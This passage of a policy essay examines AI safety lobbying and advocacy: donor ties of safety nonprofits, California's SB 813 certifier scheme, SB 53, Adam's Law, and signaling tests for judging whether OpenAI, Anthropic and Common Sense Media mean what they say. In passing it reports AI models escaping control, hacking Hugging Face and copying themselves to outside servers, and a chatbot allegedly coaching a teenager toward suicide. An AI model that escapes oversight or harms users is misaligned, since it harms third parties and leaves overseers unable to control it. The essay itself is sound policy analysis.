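Conservative critics worry instead about safety nonprofits' ties to liberal donors. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) described campaigns by Encode and the Secure AI Project for AI laws in Republican-controlled Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Encode's founder said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, is a major Democratic donor. The Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors.

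The two groups hired the same law firm in Nebraska and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there in about ten weeks. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. A few days later, he introduced a bill that Encode supported. As with company donations, the timing doesn't show that the money led to the bill, because a group has good reason to give to a politician who already agrees with it.

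Both groups told the Washington Examiner that they work with both parties, and Encode has promoted Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn. Green-Lowe shared some of the worry about partisanship. He thought advocates had been careless to rely on President Biden's executive order, and wanted them to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties.

The groups would be unlikely to help Republican legislators pass popular laws if their main loyalty were to Democrats. The bills mostly required companies to publish safety plans and follow them, much as SB 53 does, which is better evidence for Green-Lowe's complaint than for the claim that the groups favor Democrats.

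### When a strict bill came along

SB 1047 was a good test of whether safety groups would support a bill that companies tied to their donors disliked. Encode and the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic asked for a milder version. If Open Philanthropy's connections to Anthropic had controlled what its grantees asked for, a grantee's advocacy arm would not have sponsored the stricter text. The sponsors kept supporting the bill after legislators accepted some of Anthropic's amendments, but most groups that want a law to pass would have done the same.

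The Future of Life Institute is an even clearer case. Its 2023 letter asked Anthropic to pause along with all the other companies, although Tallinn had invested in Anthropic.

It is unclear whether loyalty to Anthropic would now push a nonprofit to ask for stricter or weaker rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and wrote that "their release should be blocked or reversed" if they failed to meet high safety standards. A group that wanted to please Anthropic could cite the essay and ask for something close to a licence, or follow the company's leaked federal draft and ask for much less.

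These cases are strong evidence against the claim that donors dictate what safety groups say, but weaker evidence against the subtler possibility that donors influence which groups survive. Legislators could then hear mostly one side even if no group had changed its position, as with corporate grants to like-minded charities. The Center for AI Policy's loss of funding is consistent with this, though one closure could have many causes.

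### A safe harbour for certified developers

In 2025 Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes private verifiers, sponsored SB 813, a California bill by state Senator Jerry McNerney that offered AI developers legal protection if a private body certified their products. This proposal was the hardest to classify, because supporters considered it stricter than existing law and opponents considered it a gift to the industry.

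The first version would have worked as follows, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025):

1. A private organisation applies to the state's attorney general with a plan for assessing AI products and reducing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
2. The attorney general judges the plan and the organisation's independence from the AI industry, and designates it for three years.
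3. A developer may ask the organisation to certify a model or an application.
4. If a certified product then injures someone or damages property, certification is a complete defence in court, unless the misconduct was intentional.
5. The attorney general may revoke the organisation's designation, for instance if it ignores its own plan or a certified product causes significant harm.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a similar scheme with narrower protection from lawsuits. Dean Ball, who was then a fellow at Fathom and later advised the White House, would protect developers only when someone else misused their model. Victims couldn't sue the developer if a customer used a certified model to commit fraud, but they could if the model escaped from a test and committed the fraud itself. A developer would also lose the protection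 if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball's reason is that AI will be a foundation for most other activity, like electricity or the telephone network, and nobody can sue a phone company because a swindler used the phone. Lawsuits are also an inefficient way to help victims, who receive about half of the money awarded, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. And if courts set the first standards for AI, judges and juries with no special knowledge of it will write them.

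The comparison with phone companies has a weakness, which Ball partly concedes. Many of the industries with this protection from lawsuits are among the most heavily regulated in America, and they can't opt out of that regulation, whereas under either Ball's scheme or SB 813 a developer could decline certification and remain open to lawsuits.

### Keeping the certifiers honest

Certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. Ball proposes that if the government revoked a lax certifier's licence, every developer it had certified would lose protection. That should discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

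A hypothetical example shows when this works. Suppose a lenient certifier saves each developer $10 million a year. Each developer it certifies has a 1% yearly chance of causing an accident that leads to revocation, which costs each of the certifier's customers $500 million. A developer that is the only customer expects to lose $5 million a year, which is less than it saves. With four customers, the yearly chance of at least one such accident is about 3.9%, so each expects to lose nearly $20 million a year and would do better to go elsewhere.

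But the government has to be willing to revoke a licence. If the four developers thought it would do so after only one accident in four, the expected loss would fall to about $5 million and leniency would be profitable again. Officials might well hesitate, because revoking one licence would expose several large companies to lawsuits at once, including some that had done nothing wrong. The loss would also be smaller if a developer could quickly get certified by somebody else.

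California Senate Judiciary Committee staff doubted that the attorney general could supervise the certifiers at all. The bill let the certifiers audit their own independence and barred the attorney general from changing their plans.

### The case for the shield and the case against it

Supporters called SB 813 stronger than existing law because that law required so little. In early 2025, no California law made a developer show a model to an outsider before release, and ordinary negligence law usually applies only after someone has been hurt. Certification would have required "heightened care" beforehand. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that this "creates a system of less risk than the industry standard". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists who warn about AI, signed a letter of support, according to Fathom's *Prominent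 AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025). The libertarian Reason Foundation also viewed the idea favorably.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, had the best reply. Courts can already consider whether a defendant followed good safety standards. If a certifier's standards are good, a developer can show that it followed them and will probably win. The shield therefore matters most when the standards are bad, which is when victims most need to sue. The lawyers earn money from such cases, but their argument doesn't depend on that. Ball could answer that even a careful company faces an unpredictable jury, and that developers need some reward for volunteering.

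The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its driverless cars, notices serious faults, and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer under the first version of SB 813. The staff also thought the bill would discourage companies from looking for faults, since knowing about a danger could make any resulting harm look intentional.

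Money from AI companies doesn't explain Fathom's position, if its own account is accurate. Fathom states in its *Open Letter* that it is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including frontier laboratories. But it had another interest, as it told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations that could qualify as certifiers.

The idea also has ties to AI companies. Ball credits much of it to a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, a former OpenAI adviser, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and discloses that Anthropic would be one of the companies covered. In *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, an article reposted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, Ball called a federal liability shield the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to rally behind.

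Industry trade groups opposed SB 813 even though it would let private certifiers shield companies from lawsuits. TechNet objected that the certifiers would leave out industry's views, and the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's terms too vague. Companies may still worry about such a bill if they can't control the certifiers.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to weaken the legal shield from a complete defence to a rebuttable presumption, so a court would assume a certified developer had taken due care unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. That version stalled, and a reworked bill passed the state Senate in January 2026.

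| Version | What certification or an audit does in court | Who sets the standards |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats injury and property claims, unless the misconduct was intentional | Private certifiers |
| April 2025 amendments | Creates a presumption that the developer took due care | Private certifiers, within baseline rules from the attorney general |
| July 2026 | Counts as evidence, but doesn't decide the case | A seven-member state commission |
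| Signed September 2026 | Counts as evidence, but doesn't decide the case | Verifiers propose their methods, and a state agency decides who qualifies |

The pedestrian's family would fare very differently under these versions. The April presumption covered only the software's developer, so the family could sue the car company as usual. They could also challenge that presumption with evidence of the faults. Under the signed law, a jury would hear about the audit along with the other evidence.

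Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. A verifier may charge the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. OpenAI supported both measures, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

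The law that Fathom finally got shields nobody from liability and doesn't bind developers. Its opponents were right that California could create private verifiers without giving up victims' right to sue. It is unclear whether developers will use them, because the shield was the main reward for volunteering. Ohio may provide a comparison, since a bill there still offers a presumption against liability to companies whose systems pass verification, according to BillTrack50.

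After the summer's accidents, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote that AI laboratories shouldn't "grade their own homework", since the public knew about the accidents only because the companies had disclosed them. That is a good argument for outside checks, but a company with something to hide can stay out of a voluntary scheme.

### Whether weak laws grow

Safety groups that accept mild laws often defend them as a first step. American drug regulation is a good precedent. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was mostly about honest labels, and companies could sell a new medicine without testing it. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. Federal inspectors could seize it only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and in 1962 it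 also required proof that they worked. The weak law had created inspectors who could respond to the disaster and show what the law lacked, but the first big improvement came 32 years after the law passed and followed many deaths.

Cigarette regulation is the precedent on the other side. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission planned to require warnings on packets and in advertisements that smoking could cause death. The next year Congress required a much milder warning, on packets only. It barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969, and stopped states from adding their own to packets. A later version of the law also blocked some lawsuits in which smokers argued that companies had failed to warn them. The Food and Drug Administration didn't gain authority over tobacco until 2009.

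The cigarette law stopped other authorities from setting stricter rules, and its successor protected companies in court, so the industry had something valuable to defend whenever Congress reconsidered it. The 1906 act gave drug companies much less to defend. Two cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that safety groups should worry more about preemption and safe harbours than about how little a first law requires. By that standard, the 2025 version of SB 813 was a riskier first step than the 2026 version, even though it gave developers a stronger reason to accept inspection.

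Rules can also grow much faster than drug law did. Ball describes how US controls on chip exports expanded within about two years from a narrow set of products for China to a plan covering advanced computing worldwide. He presents this as a warning because each leak in the controls seemed to require a wider rule. The example is a poor guide to legislation, though, because officials can widen export controls without a new vote in Congress. They can loosen them just as easily, as the later sale of H200 chips to China showed.

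AI law itself has so far been more of a stepping stone to stricter rules. Less than a year after Newsom signed California's SB 53, Illinois went further by requiring a yearly audit. The Illinois legislature voted in May 2026, before the Hugging Face accident, so the accident can't explain the change.

California bills had regularly lost their audit requirements during the legislative process. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists SB 53, a chatbot law and a health care bill as examples. SB 813 and AB 1405 are meant to supply the professional standards that industry groups had said were missing, which should make that objection harder to repeat. Yet TechNet, which had signed a letter raising that objection, opposed SB 813 when the bill would have created a commission to write such standards. It preferred national and international standards.

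The new laws could also become a reason to delay mandatory audits. The state has until 2028 to decide how verifiers qualify and until 2029 to open the auditor registry. A legislator who proposes mandatory audits in 2027 will probably hear that California should finish building its voluntary system first.

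## How to tell sincere safety advocacy from cover

When someone argues that mandatory audits should wait, a legislator can't tell from the words alone whether the speaker wants good standards or no audits, since sincere and insincere advocates both have reason to say the same thing. Better evidence is what advocates stand to lose by taking a position and whether they keep to it.

### Costly signals

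Employers face the same problem, since every applicant claims to be capable. Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) showed that education can separate good applicants from bad ones even if it teaches them nothing. Suppose employers would pay a capable worker 2 and a less capable one 1. Studying is easier for the capable worker, so a unit of education costs them 0.5, compared with 1 for the less capable worker. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, a capable worker will study, because it costs 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. A less capable worker won't, because the same raise would cost them 1.5.

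In AI policy, a costly signal is an act that a sincere party would be willing to take and an insincere one would avoid. A sincere company, in this sense, would support a useful safety law that reduced its profits, while an insincere one would do so only if the publicity or the harm to competitors made up for the loss. The law may cost both companies the same amount, but the sincere one also values the extra safety, so it will accept a larger loss.

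Bayes' rule shows how much a company's support for a bill should change an observer's estimate that the company is sincere. Suppose the observer starts at 40%, and a bill would make the company publish documents it already writes. If 90% of sincere companies and 75% of insincere ones would back that bill, the company's support raises the estimate to (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.75), or 44%. Suppose another bill would make the company pay for accidents. If 50% of sincere companies would back it, since some think it is a bad bill, but only 5% of insincere ones would, the company's support raises the estimate from 40% to 87%.

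| What the company does | Estimate after the cheap bill | Estimate after the costly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Backs it | 44% | 87% |
| Declines to back it | 21% | 26% |

Declining the cheap bill is slightly worse news than declining the costly one, because a sincere company has so little reason to do it.

Several endorsements that each require little of a company can add up to stronger evidence of sincerity, but only if they are separate decisions. Four independent endorsements would raise the estimated probability that the company is sincere from 40% to 58%. If the company announces all four on one day as part of one strategy, the estimate should stay much closer to 44%, the figure for a single endorsement.

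An endorsement can also cost a company little if the bill is likely to pass anyway, so early support is much better evidence of sincerity than late support. Suppose a law would cost a company $300 million, and endorsing it would bring $20 million worth of goodwill. If the endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing from 40% to 60%, its expected cost is $60 million, and an insincere company would keep quiet. If the bill is already 95% likely to pass and the endorsement adds one percentage point, the expected cost is $3 million, and even an insincere company would endorse it.

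### Six tests

Cost is only one kind of evidence, and an observer can check five others. All of them can mislead.

1. **Cost to the advocate.** The question is what the position costs at the moment the advocate takes it. A rule that is expensive for a company may be worse for its competitors, though, and a company that paid for safeguards early will look as if it is giving up nothing.
2. **Public and private positions.** An observer can compare speeches with draft amendments, testimony and the letters of trade groups. Most private lobbying never becomes public, and a leaked draft may be an opening bid.
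3. **Support for specific binding text.** Backing a named bill commits a company to more than backing "regulation" does. But specific text can be bad text, as with the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444, and a sincere group may refuse to support a flawed bill.
4. **Disclosure of funding.** Hidden money is a reason for suspicion. Some donors hide for fear of retaliation, however, and openly declared money can still influence the people who receive it.
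5. **Acceptance of outside checks.** A company with nothing to hide can let people it doesn't control examine its work. It may also pick a lenient examiner, or have good security reasons to refuse a strict one.
6. **Conduct when a rule begins to bite.** Once a duty is in force, a company can comply, report its failures, dispute the wording or lobby for an exemption. This evidence can take years to arrive, and good conduct may only reflect fear of a fine.

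### Proving capture and scoring lobbying

An advocate who fails these tests may have bad motives, but that doesn't establish regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both professors at Harvard, argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars diagnose capture too easily. Their standard of proof has three parts:

1. The accuser states what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could defeat.
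2. Policy moved away from that and towards the industry's interest.
3. The industry acted with the intent to cause the move, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a replacement, from weak capture, where the regulation still helps but less than it should. Carpenter uses "corrosive capture" for industry influence that weakens rules rather than using them to keep competitors out. Most accusations about AI laws are of weak, corrosive capture, which is milder than the word "capture" suggests.

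The London think tank InfluenceMap systematically compares companies' public and private positions on climate policy. Its analysts list policy questions, such as a company's stance on carbon taxes, and gather evidence from sources including the company's website, its chief executive's speeches and its replies to government consultations. They score the evidence from −2 for opposition to +2 for strong support, using benchmarks such as the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The company's grade, from A+ to F, also reflects the positions of its trade associations, so it can't easily improve its grade by leaving unpopular lobbying to them. A separate figure measures how intensively the company lobbies.

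An average score can hide a difference between a company's public statements and its lobbying. A company that scores +2 and +1 for speeches but −2 and −1 for letters to legislators averages zero, the same as a company with no opinion. InfluenceMap reduces this problem by publishing the scores for each kind of source as well as the overall grade.

Nobody appears to have built an equivalent for AI. Existing trackers follow election spending or grade companies' safety practices. AI also has no agreed benchmark for judging policy requests. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews the evidence but doesn't recommend policies. A scorer could instead compare requests with the text of a bill. A company that asks to remove an audit requirement, for example, is asking for a less binding rule, whether or not audits are useful.

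### OpenAI's request to widen SB 53

In August 2025 OpenAI warned Governor Newsom against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to an environmental law that OpenAI blamed for making housing harder to build. On 21 August 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company called SB 53 an "important foundation" and asked the state to extend it by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development.

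OpenAI probably gave up less by making the request than it seems. It had already started to install such safeguards after the Hugging Face hack, and said they had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A law would make competitors spend the same money. The legislative session had only ten days left, so the legislature could hardly have acted that year. OpenAI could not have asked much sooner, though, since the hack happened in July.

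Darren Kimura, who runs the AI-control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could become a "moat" against smaller developers if they eventually applied to more companies. That would require lowering SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, but OpenAI has asked for rules that apply only to large developers. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that frontier rules should cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and should not become a policy against open models. The competitors that would have to catch up are large. Constantin reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI.

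OpenAI's proposed text had a specific but narrow definition of a serious incident: conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A model that escaped and copied itself to a legitimately rented server might not meet that definition, although its developer would have lost control of it. OpenAI's September proposal for notifying victims was a little wider because it also covered models that alter or destroy someone's systems.

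OpenAI's account of its own record is less reliable. Lehane's essay lists SB 53 among the laws that the company "has supported", but doesn't mention that OpenAI opposed the bill before it passed. In April 2026, an OpenAI witness in Illinois still warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. By September, the company wanted states to "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted. A company can sincerely change its position after its own models hack someone, but the change would be more convincing if the company acknowledged its earlier position.

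Lehane also endorsed four California bills on 9 September that had already passed the legislature. Newsom signed one of them, SB 813, the same day. Three of the four put almost no burden on OpenAI, because SB 813 is voluntary for developers, AB 1405 regulates auditors, and AB 1864 regulates companies that make synthetic DNA. The exception was SB 1119, known as Adam's Law.

### OpenAI and Adam's Law

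The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that chatbot companies must either determine users' ages or protect everyone as a minor. Companies that allow children must assess risks before release, provide help in a crisis, and take reasonable measures against harmful output such as simulated romance. Children can chat for at most two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting.

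SB 1119's penalties are much heavier than SB 53's. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). If a faulty crisis protocol affected 10,000 children, negligence could cost a company up to $50 million. Families can also sue if certain violations cause actual harm. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that no other AI or privacy bill of that session gave individuals a new right to sue.

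OpenAI's Ann O'Leary worked with the bill's authors in negotiations that Forlini describes as sometimes heated. OpenAI said its role was to educate policymakers about how its models work, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Trade groups had taken a harder line in public. In April a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

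The bill changed in ways that companies would welcome. The April version required yearly audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, but the final law requires them every two years. The final law also lets companies leave a chatbot's memory of past conversations on for users aged 16 and 17 if they add safeguards. OpenAI had described memory as integral to a safe experience for teenagers.

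The most suspicious change narrowed the situations in which families could sue. The Assembly made it on 28 August, three days before the final votes (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). OpenAI's letter to Newsom expressing "strong" support is dated the same day. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Altman tried to speak to the governor that week, although a person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. The letter and OpenAI's public statement, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), each list seven kinds of provision that the company supports, but neither list includes the right to sue.

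By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this doesn't prove capture. Narrowing the right to sue served the industry, and someone could argue that the public needed the wider version. But nobody has shown that OpenAI asked for the change, or that legislators made it for OpenAI rather than for the several other companies involved. Buffy Wicks, one of the law's authors, said they "held the line on the essential safeguards", according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Wicks had an interest in saying so, but the law does still let families sue.

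OpenAI's support came late, after the Senate had passed an earlier version 39 to 0 in May, so it probably did little for the bill's chances in the legislature. It may have mattered more to Newsom, who had vetoed a similar bill the year before. Ten days before the letter, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and other features that the law would require. Building that product cost money, so OpenAI deserves some credit for it, but with those features already in place, OpenAI gave up less by endorsing the bill.

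Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which advocates for AI regulation, argues that public distrust has made it untenable for companies to oppose every rule, so the next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". This explanation fits OpenAI's behaviour well, but so does the theory that OpenAI became more worried about its models and still wanted to limit its legal bills. The evidence from Adam's Law therefore shouldn't change anyone's view much.

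Evidence from laws already in force is mixed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. But OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face hack when SB 53 didn't require it to. That is better evidence of good faith than any of the September endorsements, although Hugging Face might have made the hack public anyway.

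### Anthropic, before and after Adam's Law

Anthropic was reportedly able to "negotiate out of" Adam's Law because the company doesn't allow users under 18. Forlini reports this just after an OpenAI spokesperson's account of the talks, without identifying the source.

Most of the law's duties apply only to companies that allow children, and the text names no company. "Exemption" is too strong a word for this, because an adults-only service must still determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for minors. It must also publish how it does so, and prosecutors can penalise it if it fails to comply. Limiting the other duties is reasonable, since requiring parental controls on a service that bans children would make little sense, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want the limit.

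The carve-out for adults-only chatbots leaves a gap. Suppose a 15-year-old gets past the age check of one of these chatbots, which then encourages self-harm. The family probably couldn't use the new right to sue in Adam's Law, because that right depends on duties that bind only services open to children. They could still sue under ordinary negligence law, which Adam's Law leaves in place. How much the gap matters depends on how well the age checks work.

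The best evidence of Anthropic's sincerity is its endorsement of SB 53 in 2025, which came before the final votes and while OpenAI opposed the bill. A month later, David Sacks was attacking the company from the White House. The endorsement did Anthropic real political harm, though the direct burden was modest because the company already published a safety framework. Before the endorsement, legislators had also cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic as a supporter of this milder version.

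Anthropic looks weakest when its public positions are compared with its private ones. Dario Amodei's public call for the power to block dangerous models is hard to reconcile with the company's leaked federal draft. Amodei may have been describing the law he wants, while the draft reflected what he thought Congress would pass. Legislators negotiating with Anthropic could still fairly conclude that it would accept far less than its chief executive asks for publicly.

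Anthropic has a better record of disclosing its political giving, since it voluntarily disclosed its gift to Public First Action. It also endorsed the yearly outside audits in Illinois's SB 315. But it dropped its own promise to pause before it ever had to act on it.

On 29 September Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman both signed a White House accord in which companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia as signatories too. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). These companies disagree sharply about AI laws but all signed, so their signatures don't help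 tell them apart. Refusing the president in public would have been a much stronger signal, but it is hard to say what it would have shown.

### Common Sense Media

The tests change for a nonprofit such as Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group. It has no compliance costs under a safety law, but it can lose donors, allies or influence. It lost some allies when it decided to merge its ballot measure with OpenAI's, and several of them objected in an open letter. But it lost them by compromising with a company, so the loss is no evidence that it is devoted to strict rules. A sacrifice shows that an organisation wants something, but an observer still has to work out what that is.

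Its record on binding text is excellent. It backed AB 1064, and even the milder measure it agreed with OpenAI would have been enforceable.

How well Common Sense Media did on disclosure depends on the audience. It announced the partnership in a press release with OpenAI's name in the headline, but the later emails to child-safety groups credited the measure to Common Sense. Its tax returns are public, like those of nearly all US charities, but they come out too late to help a group that has to decide within days whether to sign a letter.

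Common Sense Media's hardest test will come after July 2027, when most of Adam's Law takes effect. If ChatGPT then violates the law, the group will have to decide how strongly to criticise OpenAI, its former partner.

### Where the results conflict

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Common Sense Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the advocate | Mostly low, because support came late | Moderate for SB 53 | Lost allies, but over a compromise |
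| Public and private positions | Unknown for Adam's Law | Conflict over federal law | No known conflict |
| Specific binding text | Yes | Yes, often after softening it | Yes |
| Disclosure of funding | Yes in its own letters, no in the children's coalition | Yes for its largest known gift | Yes in public, less clear in emails |
| Outside checks | Supports audits in several bills | Supports audits and mandatory testing | Little evidence |
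| Conduct when a rule bites | Mixed | Dropped its promise to pause | Too early to tell |

OpenAI does well on binding text and outside checks but poorly on cost. Because of their timing, its September endorsements should raise confidence in its sincerity by closer to the four points for the bill that would cost a company little than the 47 points for the bill that would cost it a lot. Counting endorsements alone would suggest that OpenAI had become one of the strongest supporters of AI regulation in the industry. OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by backing one of the three main federal proposals before a committee votes on it. It could also draft its SB 53 amendment and keep supporting it if legislators add larger fines.

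Anthropic has endorsed state laws but proposed a weak federal one. The federal draft should count for more than a speech, because a company that writes its own bill can ask for what it wants. But the draft shouldn't cancel out Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which came when an endorsement could have changed the outcome.

Comparing an organization's private positions with its public ones would probably reveal the most about its sincerity, but this is the hardest test to run. On 4 August 2026, the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, then declined to release it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Outsiders therefore can't compare what the companies accepted in that review with what they say in public.

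### Laws against false safety claims

Some of the missing evidence would become available if more companies faced penalties for misleading people about safety. SB 53 already bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A company that advertised a test it never ran could therefore be fined up to $1 million.

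Legislators added an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This is sensible because it protects a researcher whose method later fails but not a company that never checked. A bigger weakness is that the law covers only statements about "catastrophic risk." The text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law would not help a school that bought a "safety-tested" homework chatbot.

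Ordinary consumer law covers more products. The Federal Trade Commission Act bars deceptive business practices, and the commission has long treated a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choice. The commission doesn't have to prove intent, and companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. In 2024 the commission accused Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons. The settlement barred such claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

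Consumer law is less useful against misleading lobbying. The commission mostly can't reach charities, and the US Constitution strongly protects arguments about whether a bill should pass. It gives less protection to a company's statements about its own conduct. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that Nike could face a false-advertising suit over statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, even those made in press releases and letters. Nike settled the case the next year, before a trial could establish whether the statements were false.

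A ban on false statements could also make companies say less about danger. A cautious lawyer might tell executives to stop discussing catastrophic risk in interviews. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish frameworks and risk assessments, so they can't avoid the subject entirely.

States can also turn promises into contracts, which give an attorney general much more to enforce than ordinary voluntary commitments do. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta has since begun investigating the hack.

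### Donor disclosure and independent audits

California already requires many political advertisements to name the three largest donors who gave at least $50,000. The same rule could cover advocacy groups' websites and requests for endorsements. Lobbying rules could also require companies to report which side they took and attach any bill text they proposed. The public could then compare Anthropic's federal draft with Amodei's essay without a leak. Companies would object that negotiation requires some privacy, which is a fair reason to keep phone calls private but a weaker reason to withhold text they want Congress to enact.

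Audits help show how companies behave once a rule applies. By WilmerHale's count, SB 813 and AB 1405 made California the third state with an official AI auditing framework, after Connecticut and Virginia. Adam's Law goes further and requires audits, with the first due by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

The public will see little of what those auditors find. A company must post a high-level summary of each report and send the attorney general a longer one. An officer attests that the longer summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report might describe how to get around a chatbot's safeguards. But the company shouldn't summarise its own audit. If the auditor wrote the public summary, parents could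 compare it with the company's advertisements.
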